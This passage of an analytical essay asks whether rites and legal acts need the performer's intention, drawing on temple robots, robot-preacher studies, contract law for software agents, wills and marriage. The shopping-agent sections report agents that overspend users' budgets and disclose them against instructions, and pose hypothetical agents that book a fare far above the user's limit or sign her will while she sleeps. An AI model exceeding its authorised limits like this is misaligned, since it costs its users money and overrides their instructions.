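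This requirement is fairly low, and it resembles the Catholic rule that an unbeliever can baptise if he intends to do what the Church does. A robot in the temple could lift the lamp correctly and at the right moment, but it would be harder to say that it had come to worship rather than been switched on where worship takes place.

Michael Houseman and Carlo Severi objected that this account mostly describes what ritual action is not. Laidlaw and Humphrey partly agree, but reply that the rules defining each act supply the positive part of the theory. But rules can determine which act someone performs only if they do not refer to the performer's intention. Islamic prayer may therefore be a more damaging case for them, because only niyyah, the worshipper's intention, separates the noon prayer from the afternoon one.

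Many Jains believe that the ritual has automatic effects, but some religious teachers object to this idea and tell worshippers to learn a meaning for each act and to mean it as they perform it. Laidlaw and Humphrey call this "meaning to mean". A robot's lamp-worship might satisfy Jains who believe in automatic effects, but it could not satisfy these teachers.

### Taking part as acceptance

Roy Rappaport, an American anthropologist, was more interested in what a ritual does to its performers. His *Ritual, Time, and Eternity* (1992) defines ritual as a more or less unchanging sequence of formal acts and utterances that the performers did not devise. By performing it, they show themselves and others that they accept the order it represents. This acceptance is public, whereas belief is private and perhaps knowable only to the believer. Acceptance creates obligations even for someone who does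 not believe in the order and has no plan to comply with it, much as an insincere promise does on Austin's account.

Rappaport's argument is weakest where he infers acceptance from participation. He says it would be self-contradictory to reject a liturgical order while performing it. But people do contradict themselves, and a forced convert or a spy at a religious service may reject every word he recites. If a community holds him to those words anyway, he is bound because that community applies an objective test, and another community could excuse him. Laidlaw and Humphrey question whether ritual is communication at all, since Rappaport himself admits that the sender and the receiver are often the same person. They think his point about commitment probably holds even if ritual is not communication.

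Rappaport's theory only partly supports the case for machine performers. It removes the need for belief, which a machine may lack, but the performer must still be able to take on obligations, so capacity again matters more than intention. If a robot recites a creed and then breaks one of its rules, it is unclear what obligation the robot has breached or who could hold the robot to it.

### The patron and the priests

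None of these three theories quite describes how Hindu practice divides up intention. A rite commonly opens with a *sankalpa*, a declaration of resolve, in which the patron, or *yajamana*, states his name and family line, the place and date, and the purpose of the rite, such as a son's recovery or a safe move into a new house. Priests then perform most of the rite for a fee, and the patron receives its benefit.

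The same division appears in the older Vedic rituals, which could involve up to sixteen priests. When a priest makes an offering to Agni, the patron says that it is for Agni and "not for me". Staal cites a traditional definition from a manual by Katyayana that names three elements of ritual: the substance offered, the deity, and this formula of renunciation. He considers the definition inadequate, but it counts a statement by the patron among the basic elements of ritual, which fits poorly with the view that ritual is only activity.

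A standard Vedic command says that a person who desires heaven should sacrifice. The Mimamsa, the Indian school that worked out how to interpret such commands, reasoned that the result belongs to the patron, who has the desire and pays for the rite. The hired priests work on his behalf and need not want heaven for him.

A machine that replaced one of the priests would therefore not need to supply the rite's purpose, just as a messenger who delivers a Muslim donor's zakat does not need to supply her niyyah. But Vedic priests must also have the right birth, training and appointment, and a robot has none of these. It is even less suited to be the patron, because it has no property to give up and presumably no wish for heaven. If a woman's AI agent books a temple rite for her sick father, the purpose must be hers, and she or someone speaking for her must declare it.

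### Wind, water and karma

Buddhist teaching seems at first to rule out any benefit from a mechanical rite. In an early discourse, the Buddha says that by karma he means intention (*cetana*). In a well-known story, a blind monk crushes insects while walking, and the Buddha clears him because he did not mean to kill them. If intention makes an act good or bad, an act done without intention should earn neither merit nor demerit.

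Tibetan Buddhists have long used prayer wheels, cylinders filled with printed mantras, and treat each turn as a recitation. People turn many by hand, but wind or a stream turns others day and night. Religion Watch's *With rise of AI, concerns about ritual automation grow in Hinduism, Buddhism* (2023) lists wind-powered wheels among the older forms of automation in South Asian religion, along with pots that drip water continuously for Hindu bathing rituals.

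Early Buddhist schools disagreed about whether a donor's merit keeps growing after he makes a gift. Some held that a man who gives a building to a monastery gains merit whenever the monks use it, even if he is asleep. The *Kathavatthu*, a Theravada book of disputed points, rejects this, partly because he might be thinking something wicked at the time. On either view, a stream that turns a prayer wheel gains no merit, but the views differ about the villager who built the wheel. On the first, he gains merit with each turn. On the Theravada view, he earned his merit when he built it, and later turns can only help others, perhaps by reminding passers-by of the teaching.

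A robot that chants sutras can be understood in the same way. The temple may gain merit by installing it, and people who hear the chanting may benefit, but the robot gains nothing unless it has intentions of its own. Gould and Walters write in the Buddhist magazine Tricycle that Buddhist robots are in many ways the ultimate renouncers, since they have no greed or bodily needs to corrupt their practice, but that a robot without such defilements may have nothing to renounce.

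### Robots at the altar

In 2017, a robotic arm performed *aarti* at the Ganpati festival in India. In this rite, a priest or devotee moves a lamp in circles before a deity. *Dis- and Re-Embodiment in Religious Practices* (2023) quotes two critics. Santosh Rao, a priest in Mumbai, said that it is wrong for a robot to do puja, and unnecessary unless someone is physically handicapped. Herman Tull, a scholar of religion at Lafayette College in Pennsylvania, said that a person performing aarti engages mentally with the deity, perhaps with love or joy. He said the robot only performs a physical act, which is not worship.

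Rao makes an exception for disabled worshippers, yet a robot would be no use to them if it could never perform puja validly. He seems to object to healthy people handing over their worship, which concerns what is permitted rather than what is valid. Or he may see the disabled person as the worshipper and the robot arm as that person's tool, like the one a nurse might use to baptise. Tull's objection is about validity, but it applies to the robot as a worshipper. A devotee who uses the arm to make his own offering could have the state of mind that Tull describes.

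According to Religion Watch, the anthropologist Holly Walters found that some Hindu devotees and priests see ritual robots as progress, while others think it a bad omen to replace practitioners. She connects the robots' appeal with the importance of correct performance in Hinduism and Buddhism, since a machine does not get tired or forget the words. The robots also meet a practical need, because fewer young people want to become priests.

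The best-known temple robot is Mindar, which Kodaiji, a 400-year-old Buddhist temple in Kyoto, introduced in 2019. It has a human-like face and an exposed metal skeleton, and it preaches 25-minute sermons from a fixed program, according to Cosmos. Tensho Goto, a monk at the temple, said Buddhism means following the Buddha's path and that it does not matter whether "a machine, a piece of scrap metal, or a tree" represents it, as the European Academy of Religion and Society's *Can AI replicate religious leaders and rituals?* reports.

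Goto's remark makes more sense if Mindar is an image rather than a priest, because nobody supposes that scrap metal can officiate. The robot represents Kannon, the bodhisattva of compassion, who takes many forms in the Lotus Sutra, and the temple's priests pray and prostrate themselves before it as they would before a statue. People can venerate a statue without asking whether it intends anything. Similarly, Xian'er, a small robot monk at Longquan Monastery in Beijing, recites mantras and answers visitors' questions, and its creator has presented it mainly as a way to reach a wider public.

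Pepper comes closer to taking a priest's place. At a funeral-industry fair in Japan in 2017, the company Nissei Eco dressed this mass-produced humanoid robot in a monk's robes and had it chant the Heart Sutra while keeping time on a percussion instrument. The price was about $450 a funeral, compared with more than $2,200 for a human priest. *Dis- and Re-Embodiment in Religious Practices* says Pepper has performed at funerals since then, but Gould and Walters report that two years after the launch nobody had booked it for one. They also note that it cannot vary its tone or hold ritual implements, so someone has to tie them to its arms.

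At memorial services in Japan, the living commonly dedicate the merit of the chanting to the person who has died. If merit requires intention, Pepper has no merit to pass on, but the family who arranged the service may have some, so the service might still help the dead. The same reasoning applies if the family plays a recording, so it gives them little reason to rent a robot instead.

### The robot preacher experiments

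Joshua Conrad Jackson, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, and his colleagues tested how people respond to such machines in *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023). They expected robots to struggle as preachers because people see them as mindless, and they reasoned that a preacher who cannot believe anything cannot show commitment to the faith (PsyPost, *Remarkable study examines the impact of real life robot preachers*).

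The researchers first surveyed 398 people leaving Kodaiji after a sermon by either Mindar or a human priest. According to Medical Xpress (2023), people who had heard Mindar found the preacher less credible and gave smaller donations. The researchers had not randomly assigned people to the sermons, so the two audiences may have differed to begin with. At a Taoist temple in Singapore, they randomly assigned 239 participants to hear the same sermon from either a human priest or the robot Pepper. Those who heard Pepper also found the preacher less credible and donated less, and they were less willing to share the message or hand out flyers for the temple. In a third study, the researchers surveyed Christians online about their reactions to an AI preacher.

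On a credibility scale from 1 to 5, the robots averaged 3.12 and the human preachers 3.51, which *Robot Preachers Get Less Respect, Fewer Donations* calls a close contest. Donations are also a rough measure of commitment. Visitors might give less because they assume that a temple with an expensive android is rich or that its priests are lazy. The researchers ran a separate pilot study to check for both.

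These studies concerned sermons, not the validity of rites. A sermon can be persuasive or dull, but it does not usually have to meet conditions to take effect. Human priests can also lack credibility and still perform valid rites. Catholics who hold that sacraments work *ex opere operato* accept a baptism even if nobody in the parish believes the priest, and a Hindu patron can receive the fruit of a rite even if the priest bores him. The experiments give a temple some reason to expect smaller donations if it replaces its preacher with a robot. To find out whether a robot's aarti counts, researchers would have to ask worshippers whether someone needs to perform it again.

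## How can software make a binding contract without intending to?

A Jain woman who lifts a lamp in the temple performs the lamp-worship whatever she privately thinks she is doing. Contract law treats people in much the same way. A man who signs a lease while telling himself it means nothing still owes the rent. Software has made contracts on this basis for decades. Airlines and currency traders run programs that make and accept offers without human supervision, and courts enforce the resulting contracts, although hardly anyone thinks the programs intend to make them.

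### Going by appearances

Common-law courts mostly decide whether two people have made a contract by applying an objective test, based on what a reasonable person in the other party's position would have understood. The American judge Learned Hand wrote in 1911 that the law would hold a party to the usual meaning of his words even if twenty bishops proved that he had meant something else. This protects people who rely on what others tell them, such as a seller who ships goods with only the buyer's order to go by.

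Inner intention still matters in a few situations, such as a mistake that the other side knows about. In the English case *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), the sellers quoted a price for hare skins per pound when they meant per piece. The judge found that the buyer could not reasonably have thought they meant that price, and decided in the sellers' favour.

The mistake must usually concern the terms of the deal. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the leading case on contracts between programs, the Singapore Court of Appeal traced this rule to *Smith v Hughes* (1871). A racehorse trainer agreed to buy a farmer's oats after receiving a sample, then refused them because they were new and he wanted old ones. The English judges held that the farmer could enforce the sale even if he knew the trainer thought the oats were old. He would lose only if he knew the trainer thought the farmer was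 promising old oats.

A joke can also form a contract if the other party reasonably takes it seriously. In *Lucy v Zehmer*, a Virginia case from 1954, a man wrote on a restaurant bill that he would sell his farm for $50,000, and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because the buyer had good reason to take him seriously. But in 1999, a New York court refused to enforce an apparent offer in a Pepsi commercial of a fighter jet for seven million points, because no reasonable viewer would have believed it.

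Sham deals also fail. If a man in debt signs his boat over to his brother, but both understand that the debtor will still own it, the document creates no rights between them.

In all these cases, a private intention counts only because the other party shared it or had reason to know of it. Someone who puts coins into a vending machine knows that the machine intends nothing, but he is dealing with its owner, who does intend to sell. He therefore has reason to take the offer seriously, unlike the viewer of the Pepsi commercial. Lord Denning explained in a 1971 case about an automatic car park that the owner makes the offer by presenting the machine as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by paying.

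### What the statutes add

When someone uses a vending machine, at least the buyer knows about the sale. When programs deal with each other, it may be that no human on either side knows a contract exists, and legislators wanted to remove any doubt that such contracts do exist.

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, is the main American text, a model statute that every state except New York has enacted. It defines an electronic agent as, roughly, a program that someone uses to act or respond on its own without a person reviewing each action. Section 14, which the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts* reproduces, lets two electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract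 with a person, for instance if the person does something they are free to refuse and have reason to know will complete the deal.

The drafters thought they had kept the requirement of intention. They wrote in their official comment, quoted by the law firm Proskauer, that "the requisite intention flows from the programming and use of the machine". Rabbi Frank defended machine matzah in a similar way, attributing the intention to the operator because the machine had none.

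Under section 9 of UETA, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. Any relevant evidence can be used to prove this, including evidence that a security procedure worked. The drafters' prefatory note adds that the actions of machines "programmed and used by people will bind the user of the machine".

Under Section 10, a person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can undo the transaction if the program gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The person must also give prompt notice, take reasonable steps to return anything received, and not have benefited from it. The typical case is a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 on a website that has no confirmation page. The website's owner cannot exclude this protection by contract. Most other errors fall under the ordinary law of mistake.

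Congress passed a similar federal law, E-SIGN, in 2000. It bars anyone from denying effect to a contract solely because an electronic agent took part, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". It does not specify when an action is attributable. Inner intention still matters under E-SIGN, which defines an electronic signature as one that a person makes or adopts "with the intent to sign the record". Presumably a person can adopt in advance the signatures that a program will attach. These statutes do not cover some acts, such as making a will.

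Virginia has a more generous rule on errors. Under the Code of Virginia's *Offer and acceptance; electronic agents* (2000), two electronic agents form a contract if their operations indicate acceptance, but a court may grant relief if the operations resulted from "fraud, electronic mistake, or the like". The rule does not require a human error, so it could cover a mistake by the program itself. However, it belongs to a statute that covers only dealings in software, data and online information, as vLex's *Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act* explains, so it would not help someone whose program bought the wrong plane ticket.

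The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. The model law binds nobody until a state enacts it. It explicitly covers non-deterministic systems, which can respond differently to the same input. Under Article 5, a contract cannot be challenged solely because no human reviewed it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they have not agreed, the law attributes the actions to the person who uses the system to perform them, even if the outcome was unexpected.

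In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) describes automated systems as tools with no independent will and explains that attribution does not depend on the user's state of mind. The drafters considered a rule for determining what a party intended or knew when its system acted. One suggestion was to look at how the system was designed and put into operation, but they eventually left the question to judges.

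Under Article 8, which states may choose to omit, the other party may not rely on a system's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it. The parties can agree to exclude this protection. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* reports that over 100 jurisdictions have adopted UNCITRAL's 1996 law on electronic commerce, and that the Commonwealth has drafted a law to help its members adopt the newer ones.

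### Tool, agent or general consent

These rules settle most cases but don't fully explain why a person should be bound by a deal she has never heard of. Lawyers have proposed that the software is her tool, that it is her legal agent, or that she consented in advance to any deal it made.

The simplest explanation is that software is a tool, and both UNCITRAL and UETA's drafters adopted it. The drafters commented that people are responsible for what their tools do because a tool "has no independent volition of its own". That reason is less convincing for an AI agent that chooses how to carry out a task, and Proskauer notes that the drafters themselves foresaw more autonomous programs. But the explanation need not depend on that reason, because a company that uses an unpredictable machine to do business has at least as much reason to answer for the results as one that uses a predictable one.

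A Canadian tribunal took this approach in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount within 90 days of buying his ticket, although the airline's terms did not allow retroactive discounts. According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, Air Canada argued that it was not liable because the chatbot was legally distinct from the company and responsible for its own mistakes. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. It found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had failed to take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate. Although the case is often cited as one about AI and contracts, the tribunal did not need to decide whether a chatbot can make a contract.

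The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's influential summary of the common law, treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. They are not agents, because an agent must be a person and must consent to act for someone else, called the principal. The rules of Jewish agency exclude machines for a similar reason. If software were an agent in law, its user would be the principal and would be bound by what it did within its actual or apparent authority. Actual authority covers what the principal has allowed the agent to do, and apparent authority covers what the principal's conduct leads outsiders reasonably to believe the agent may do. These rules would be useful because people often give AI agents limits.

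According to Gilbert + Tobin, the legal scholar Lauren Scholz has proposed treating algorithms as "constructive agents". Agency rules would then apply to them without making them persons. Contract law infers intention from words and conduct, so courts could do this without deciding whether an AI system has mental states. Another scholar, Oliver, replies that courts could not always avoid that question, because doctrines such as mistake and bad faith sometimes depend on what an agent believed. In those cases, judges would have to determine what a program believed.

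Oliver prefers the view that anyone who sets up an AI program to make contracts makes an open offer to deal on whatever terms the program proposes. This fits a 2007 English case, *Software Solutions Partners*, in which insurers let software quote prices and issue policies for them. The court held that the policies bound the insurers even while the insurers were unaware of them. But those insurers had set the criteria in advance, and Scholz objects that vague instructions do not show enough intention to support a promise.

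General consent works best where the user has described in advance what counts as acceptable, as in the Islamic rule that lets a donor pay zakat through an agent to any eligible recipient. Under this explanation, a user who gives an AI agent a vague brief has consented to almost anything it does. But if her consent covers only what she had in mind, nobody can safely deal with her agent. The tool explanation describes existing law best, but it does not show how a user could limit what her software commits her to, a problem that has long been addressed in agency law.

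### Ten bitcoin for one ether

In *Quoine v B2C2*, two programs made a contract that no sensible human would have made. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and placed about 98% of the market-making orders on it, which kept the exchange supplied with offers to buy and sell. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed those orders. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped, and the remaining orders gradually ran out.

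B2C2, a trading firm, used software that based its prices on other traders' orders. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had written most of the software. He knew it would fail if there were no orders to work from, so he had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

On 19 April the lack of orders caused the exchange's software to flag two customers, Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, as possibly unable to repay ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for about 3,092 bitcoin. Pulsar owned only about 13.5 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

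The Singapore Court of Appeal ruled four to one for B2C2 on breach of contract. All five judges agreed that the programs had made contracts between B2C2 and the two customers. Quoine's best defence was mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party actually knew that the other was mistaken about a term. A court can also set a contract aside if a party ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened.

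The majority reasoned that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, because B2C2's software was deterministic and could do only what it had been programmed to do. The trial judge had considered what Boonen knew when he wrote the program. The majority also considered what he knew up to the moment of the contract, because a programmer might discover a mistake later and let the program keep running to exploit it. They asked whether Boonen had known, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he had meant to take advantage of that. They answered no to both questions. Boonen wanted to keep the software running and protect his firm, and he thought such trades unlikely. To know of the mistake in advance, he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events".

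The majority also held that the two customers were not mistaken about the terms. Their programs had bought at the best available price, as instructed. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, which is closer to the trainer's belief that the oats were old. Quoine's main defence therefore failed whatever Boonen knew. The majority discussed his knowledge on the assumption that there had been a relevant mistake, so their rule about programmers is weaker as a precedent than it may look.

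Jonathan Mance, a retired British judge who sat on the court, dissented. He accepted that there was no mistake about a term but would have set the trades aside on grounds of fairness. He thought the majority's test left out the circumstances that usually reveal a mistake, since a programmer cannot know in advance what the market will be doing on a particular night. Mance would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought if he had known what was happening. Boonen's email to Quoine at 6.15 the next morning, about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", was good evidence of the answer. Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and he asked whether the law would enforce such trades if a mouse had eaten through a cable.

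The majority answered that the parties had chosen to trade without a final look at the terms, and that it would be artificial to imagine one for them. Certainty also matters to third parties. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had resold almost a third of the bitcoin on other exchanges. Mance pointed out that nobody had argued that those sales were a reason to keep the trades in place, and that a court could refuse to set a contract aside when innocent buyers would suffer. His test seems fairer to people on both sides of such trades, although it gives traders less certainty.

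The majority's reasoning is harder to apply to an AI agent. The majority traced the price back to the line of code that set it, and then to the man who wrote that line. An agent built on a language model has no such line. The engineers who trained the model do not know the user or what she is buying, and the user may have written only a sentence of instructions. The problem would remain even if the model always gave the same answer to the same input, because nobody would have chosen the price. The trial judge had expected the law to develop for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

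The majority also referred to the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm", so a court could ask what the user knew instead. But a user who pays no attention would never know of anyone's mistake and could keep every windfall. The legal scholars Low and Mik had raised a similar worry about automated trading in general. Mance's test avoids this problem because it does not depend on what anyone knew in advance or on how the software works.

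### Software that shops

The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes several agents of this kind that technology companies launched for consumers in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI added a checkout to its chatbot, and Amazon's "Buy For Me" feature sends a customer's payment details to other shops and orders from them. Companies have also written shared protocols that let an agent show a shop what its user has authorised.

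These agents don't always follow instructions. In a study that Gilbert + Tobin report, AI agents shopping for mobile phones went well over the user's maximum budget about 10% of the time, and closer to 20% when the budget was mid-range. They also routinely revealed the budget to the seller after the user told them not to.

A car dealer's chatbot in the United States agreed to sell a man a new Chevy Tahoe for one dollar and called this "a legally binding offer". Under an objective test, this clearly did not create a contract, because the man had coaxed the chatbot into saying it and could not reasonably have believed that the dealer meant to sell the car at that price.

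The Future of Privacy Forum thinks current shopping agents could qualify as electronic agents under UETA and can probably bind their users. It adds that, under section 10, a user may undo a purchase if she had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, read section 10 the same way and advise companies to let customers review each purchase before it is final. They wrote in January 2025 that this area of law was largely untested.

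The advice is good, but their reading seems too generous to users. Section 10 protects an individual who makes an error in dealing with "the electronic agent of another person". A woman whose own shopping agent makes the error on an airline's website is in a different position. She could argue that if the agent's acts count as hers, its errors should too. The airline would reply that two programs made the deal, so the ordinary law of mistake applies.

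### A $4,900 ticket

Suppose a woman in Ohio tells her shopping agent to book her a flight to Lisbon for at most $500. The cheap seats have sold out. While she sleeps, the agent accepts a non-refundable business-class fare of $4,900 on the airline's website.

Under section 14 of UETA, it does not matter that no human knew about the deal. If the agent is her tool, its order counts as hers, and she needs a defence such as mistake to escape the contract. Under the American rule, as Stern and Greenwood set it out, the mistake must concern a basic assumption and significantly harm her, and she must not bear the risk of it. The airline must also have had reason to know of the mistake, or the contract must be unconscionable. She did assume that the agent would obey, and $4,400 is a significant loss. But the airline only saw someone buy a business-class seat at its normal price, and a court might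 well hold that people who use shopping agents accept the risk that the agents will disobey.

She probably owes the $4,900 under the other two explanations as well. If the software was her legal agent, it had actual authority to spend only $500, but it probably had apparent authority to spend more because she had given it a working card and sent it to buy tickets. If she gave general consent, she showed the airline by her conduct that she would accept what her agent accepted, without revealing her limit. Whether she can recover any of the money from the company that sold her the agent is a separate question.

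Suppose the agent sends her $500 limit to the airline along with the order, and the airline's software ignores it. The airline then has reason to know of the mistake. The agent has no apparent authority to spend $4,900, and the airline can see that she consented to spend no more than $500. She should escape the contract under any of the three explanations.

If Ohio had a rule like Article 8 of UNCITRAL's Model Law, the results would be similar. She could not disown the purchase if the limit was hidden, because the airline had no reason to know that the purchase was unexpected. If the limit was visible, she would still have to show that she could not reasonably have expected the overspending. Gilbert + Tobin write that with AI "the unexpected is to be expected", and her argument becomes harder to make as more people learn that shopping agents break their budgets.

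The three explanations lead to different results if the mistake is the airline's. Suppose it means to charge $4,900 but lists the seat at $49, and the woman's agent notes in its log that the price is probably an error before buying. An agent's knowledge normally counts as its principal's, so if the software is legally her agent, she knew of the mistake and the airline can get out of the contract. If it is her tool, the *Quoine* majority would ask what the humans knew. She was asleep, and unless someone had set the software to look for pricing errors, she may keep the seat. She would probably keep it under Oliver's open-offer theory too, because he designed it to avoid asking what an AI program believed. Mance's test gives the more sensible answer here, since any reasonable traveller who read the log would recognise the error.

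Many companies avoid these problems by asking the user to approve each purchase. A user who clicks "Buy" has agreed in the ordinary way, even if she did not read the details. Proskauer expects such checks to weaken as people come to want speed and grow used to their agents.

### Terms that nobody considered

Two AI agents may also settle a term that neither user has thought about. Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the ‘Objective’ Theory of Contracts*, argues that the law has no reason to enforce a language model's output when it is entirely disconnected from anyone's intention. He rejects the idea that appearances are enough to make a contract, because it would mean that a language model with no mental states could bind itself. In his view, courts rely on appearances because they are good evidence of what people mean. Hoffman, in *Agentic...Zombies?*, recommends the article with reservations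 and calls the objective theory a doctrine "that everyone teaches and almost nobody believes".

Judges may have more than one reason for relying on appearances. In *The Objective Theories of Contract and the Role of Fault*, Cohen finds four versions of the theory in contract law. One treats appearances as evidence of intention, as Toomey does. The other three rely on what a party's words and conduct manifest, what the parties wrote down, or what an average party would mean. According to Cohen's abstract, as reproduced by LexBlog, the version based on writing faults a party that doesn't protect itself by writing down its terms or reading the other side's. A user who lets an AI agent negotiate and never reads the result is at fault in that sense.

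Toomey's argument is strongest against an AI system that makes a contract for itself. When an AI system acts for a user, the user nearly always intends something, such as getting to Lisbon. The airline in the example also held a seat for her that it could have sold to someone else, which gives it a claim even if nobody meant to agree on $4,900. If she had cancelled a minute later, before anyone had relied on the deal, there would be much less reason to enforce it.

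According to *Artificial Intelligence and Contract Formation* (2025), an AI system could take part in a contract in the full sense only if it acted on its own intentions, shared goals with others, recognised the authority of law and accepted the contract as a binding commitment. The chapter calls language models "talkers, not doers", but the spread of shopping agents has made that description outdated. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) requires none of the abilities the chapter lists, because under it the contract binds the user and not the program.

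AI may still help courts work out what people intended. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) removed a negotiated term from real contracts and had people and language models predict it from the rest of the document. Lay people were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time, and language models 88% of the time. When the parties had chosen something unusual, the models' accuracy fell to about 60%. A court could use such a prediction as evidence of what a user would have agreed to. But people had chosen the terms of these contracts. If two AI agents had settled every term, an accurate prediction might show only what another AI agent would have written.

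## Which legal acts still need a person to mean them?

An AI agent can commit its user to a plane ticket she has never seen, but it cannot make a will for her, marry on her behalf or swear to what she witnessed. These acts are closer to rites than to purchases because the person herself has to take part, usually using set words or forms and often in front of witnesses.

### Wills

The Wills Act 1837 still governs wills in England and Wales. The Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law* (2025) summarises the Act's rules and proposes replacing it. A will must be in writing, and the person making it (the testator) must sign it in front of at least two witnesses, who then sign as well. Someone else may sign for the testator, but only in her presence and with her authority. The signature must show that she intends the will to have legal effect.

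A will is invalid if the testator never meant it, even if it is properly signed. In *Lister v Smith* (1863), a man signed a codicil, an addition to his will, purely to put pressure on a relative. The court refused to give effect to it because he had only been pretending. The court applied a subjective test, whereas the court in *Lucy v Zehmer* used an objective one to hold the joking farm owner to his word. The people named in a will, unlike a buyer, have usually given nothing in return, so it is less unfair to them if a judge asks what the testator really had in mind.

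The testator must also know and approve what the will says, which means she understands it and its effects and intends to make it in those terms. She needs capacity too. Under *Banks v Goodfellow* (1870), she must be able to understand that she is making a will, how much she owns and who has a claim on her, and no delusion or mental disorder may distort her choices. She is dead by the time a court considers these questions, so judges rely heavily on outward signs. If the will looks rational and she signed it properly, a challenger must produce evidence that casts doubt on her capacity. Leo XIII similarly presumed a minister's intention from a correctly performed rite.

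A person making a will can form the intention some time before she signs it. In *Parker v Felgate* (1883), a woman instructed her solicitor to prepare a will while she was well enough, but was gravely ill when it was ready. The court upheld the will because she could still understand that it was the one she had asked for. A Catholic theologian might call this a virtual intention.

None of these rules requires the testator to write the will herself. If a widow has a chatbot draft one, reads it, understands it and signs it before two witnesses, it should be as valid as a will that a lawyer drafted. Suppose instead that she tells an AI agent to divide her savings among the relatives who deserve them most, and signs the result unread. The will meets the formal requirements, but she does not know who will inherit, and a court that learned of this might well find that she had not approved the terms.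 She could validly leave the money to trustees with a power to choose among her relatives, because she would then know and approve the terms, which let the trustees choose. If the agent adds her signature while she sleeps, the will is invalid.

AI drafting also creates a problem when a will's wording is wrong. An English court can correct a will that fails to carry out the testator's intentions because of a clerical error or because the drafter misunderstood her instructions, but not if the drafter deliberately chose words without realising their legal effect. The Law Commission objects that the remedy therefore depends on the drafter's state of mind rather than the testator's. If the drafter was a chatbot, a judge would have to decide whether it chose a phrase deliberately. The Commission would extend the power to cases where the drafter "failed to understand" the language, which still assumes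 a drafter capable of understanding. It would be simpler to ask only whether the words carry out what the testator wanted.

### Marriage

Courts care much more about whether a couple meant to marry than about why. In 1954 a Belgian woman in London married an Englishman she barely knew to get British nationality, and they parted straight after the ceremony. A Belgian court later declared the marriage void as a sham. The House of Lords disagreed in *Vervaeke v Smith* (1982), because the two had meant to become husband and wife in law, even if they never meant to live together.

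A couple who go through a wedding as a joke do not intend to become married. In *McClurg v Terry* (1870), a New Jersey court annulled the marriage of two young people who had done this, although a real justice of the peace had conducted the ceremony. Muslim jurists who follow the Prophet's saying about earnest and jest would have held the couple to the marriage.

Some legal systems let a proxy say the words at a wedding. In *Apt v Apt*, decided in the 1940s, the English courts recognised a wedding in Buenos Aires at which a proxy stood in for a bride who was in England. They reasoned that using a proxy affected how she gave her consent, not whether she gave it. Montana allows a wedding with two proxies and neither spouse present, mainly for members of the armed forces. But the bride in *Apt* had already chosen her husband, and her proxy only expressed that choice, whereas an AI agent that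 picked a husband for its user would be making the choice itself.

In a recent Dutch case, a couple consented to marry but did not say the words the law requires. They married in Zwolle on 19 April 2025, with a friend acting as registrar for the day, and wanted a light-hearted ceremony. He asked whether they would keep supporting and teasing each other, then declared them "above all a team, a crazy couple", in the translation given by The Independent's *ChatGPT marriage vows ruled invalid in the Netherlands, court rules*. The couple never declared before a registrar and witnesses, as Dutch law requires, that they accepted each other as spouses and would faithfully fulfil the duties that the law attaches to marriage.

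A municipal registrar attended but did not intervene. According to NL Times' *Couple denies using ChatGPT for wedding ceremony after court annuls marriage* (2026), a guest asked whether the couple should repeat their "I do" when they cut the cake, and the registrar said there was no need. Another official later noticed the omission while listening to a recording of the ceremony.

On 5 January 2026, the Overijssel District Court ordered the town to strike out the marriage certificate. Arab News' *Dutch couple's marriage annulled due to ChatGPT speech* (2026) reported the couple's argument that they had intended to marry whatever the wording. The court's reasons don't suggest that it doubted them. It held that the declaration creates a marriage, so without one they were not married. The court considered whether the couple's answers amounted to the same declaration and found that they did not.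 A paraphrase that mentioned the legal duties might therefore have been enough, whereas the Catholic Church treats a baptism as invalid if the minister says "we" instead of "I".

ChatGPT's role in the case is disputed. According to the ruling, the friend used it to write the speech. The couple say that he wrote the speech himself and only asked the chatbot whether it was legally valid. Either way, a friend working alone could have left out the same sentence, and the wedding would have been valid if a chatbot had written a speech that included it.

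A marriage can be harder to undo once the right words are recorded. The Dutch case note *JPF 2016/56* (2016) concerns a marriage that replaced a registered partnership. The court found no mistake and refused to strike out the certificate.

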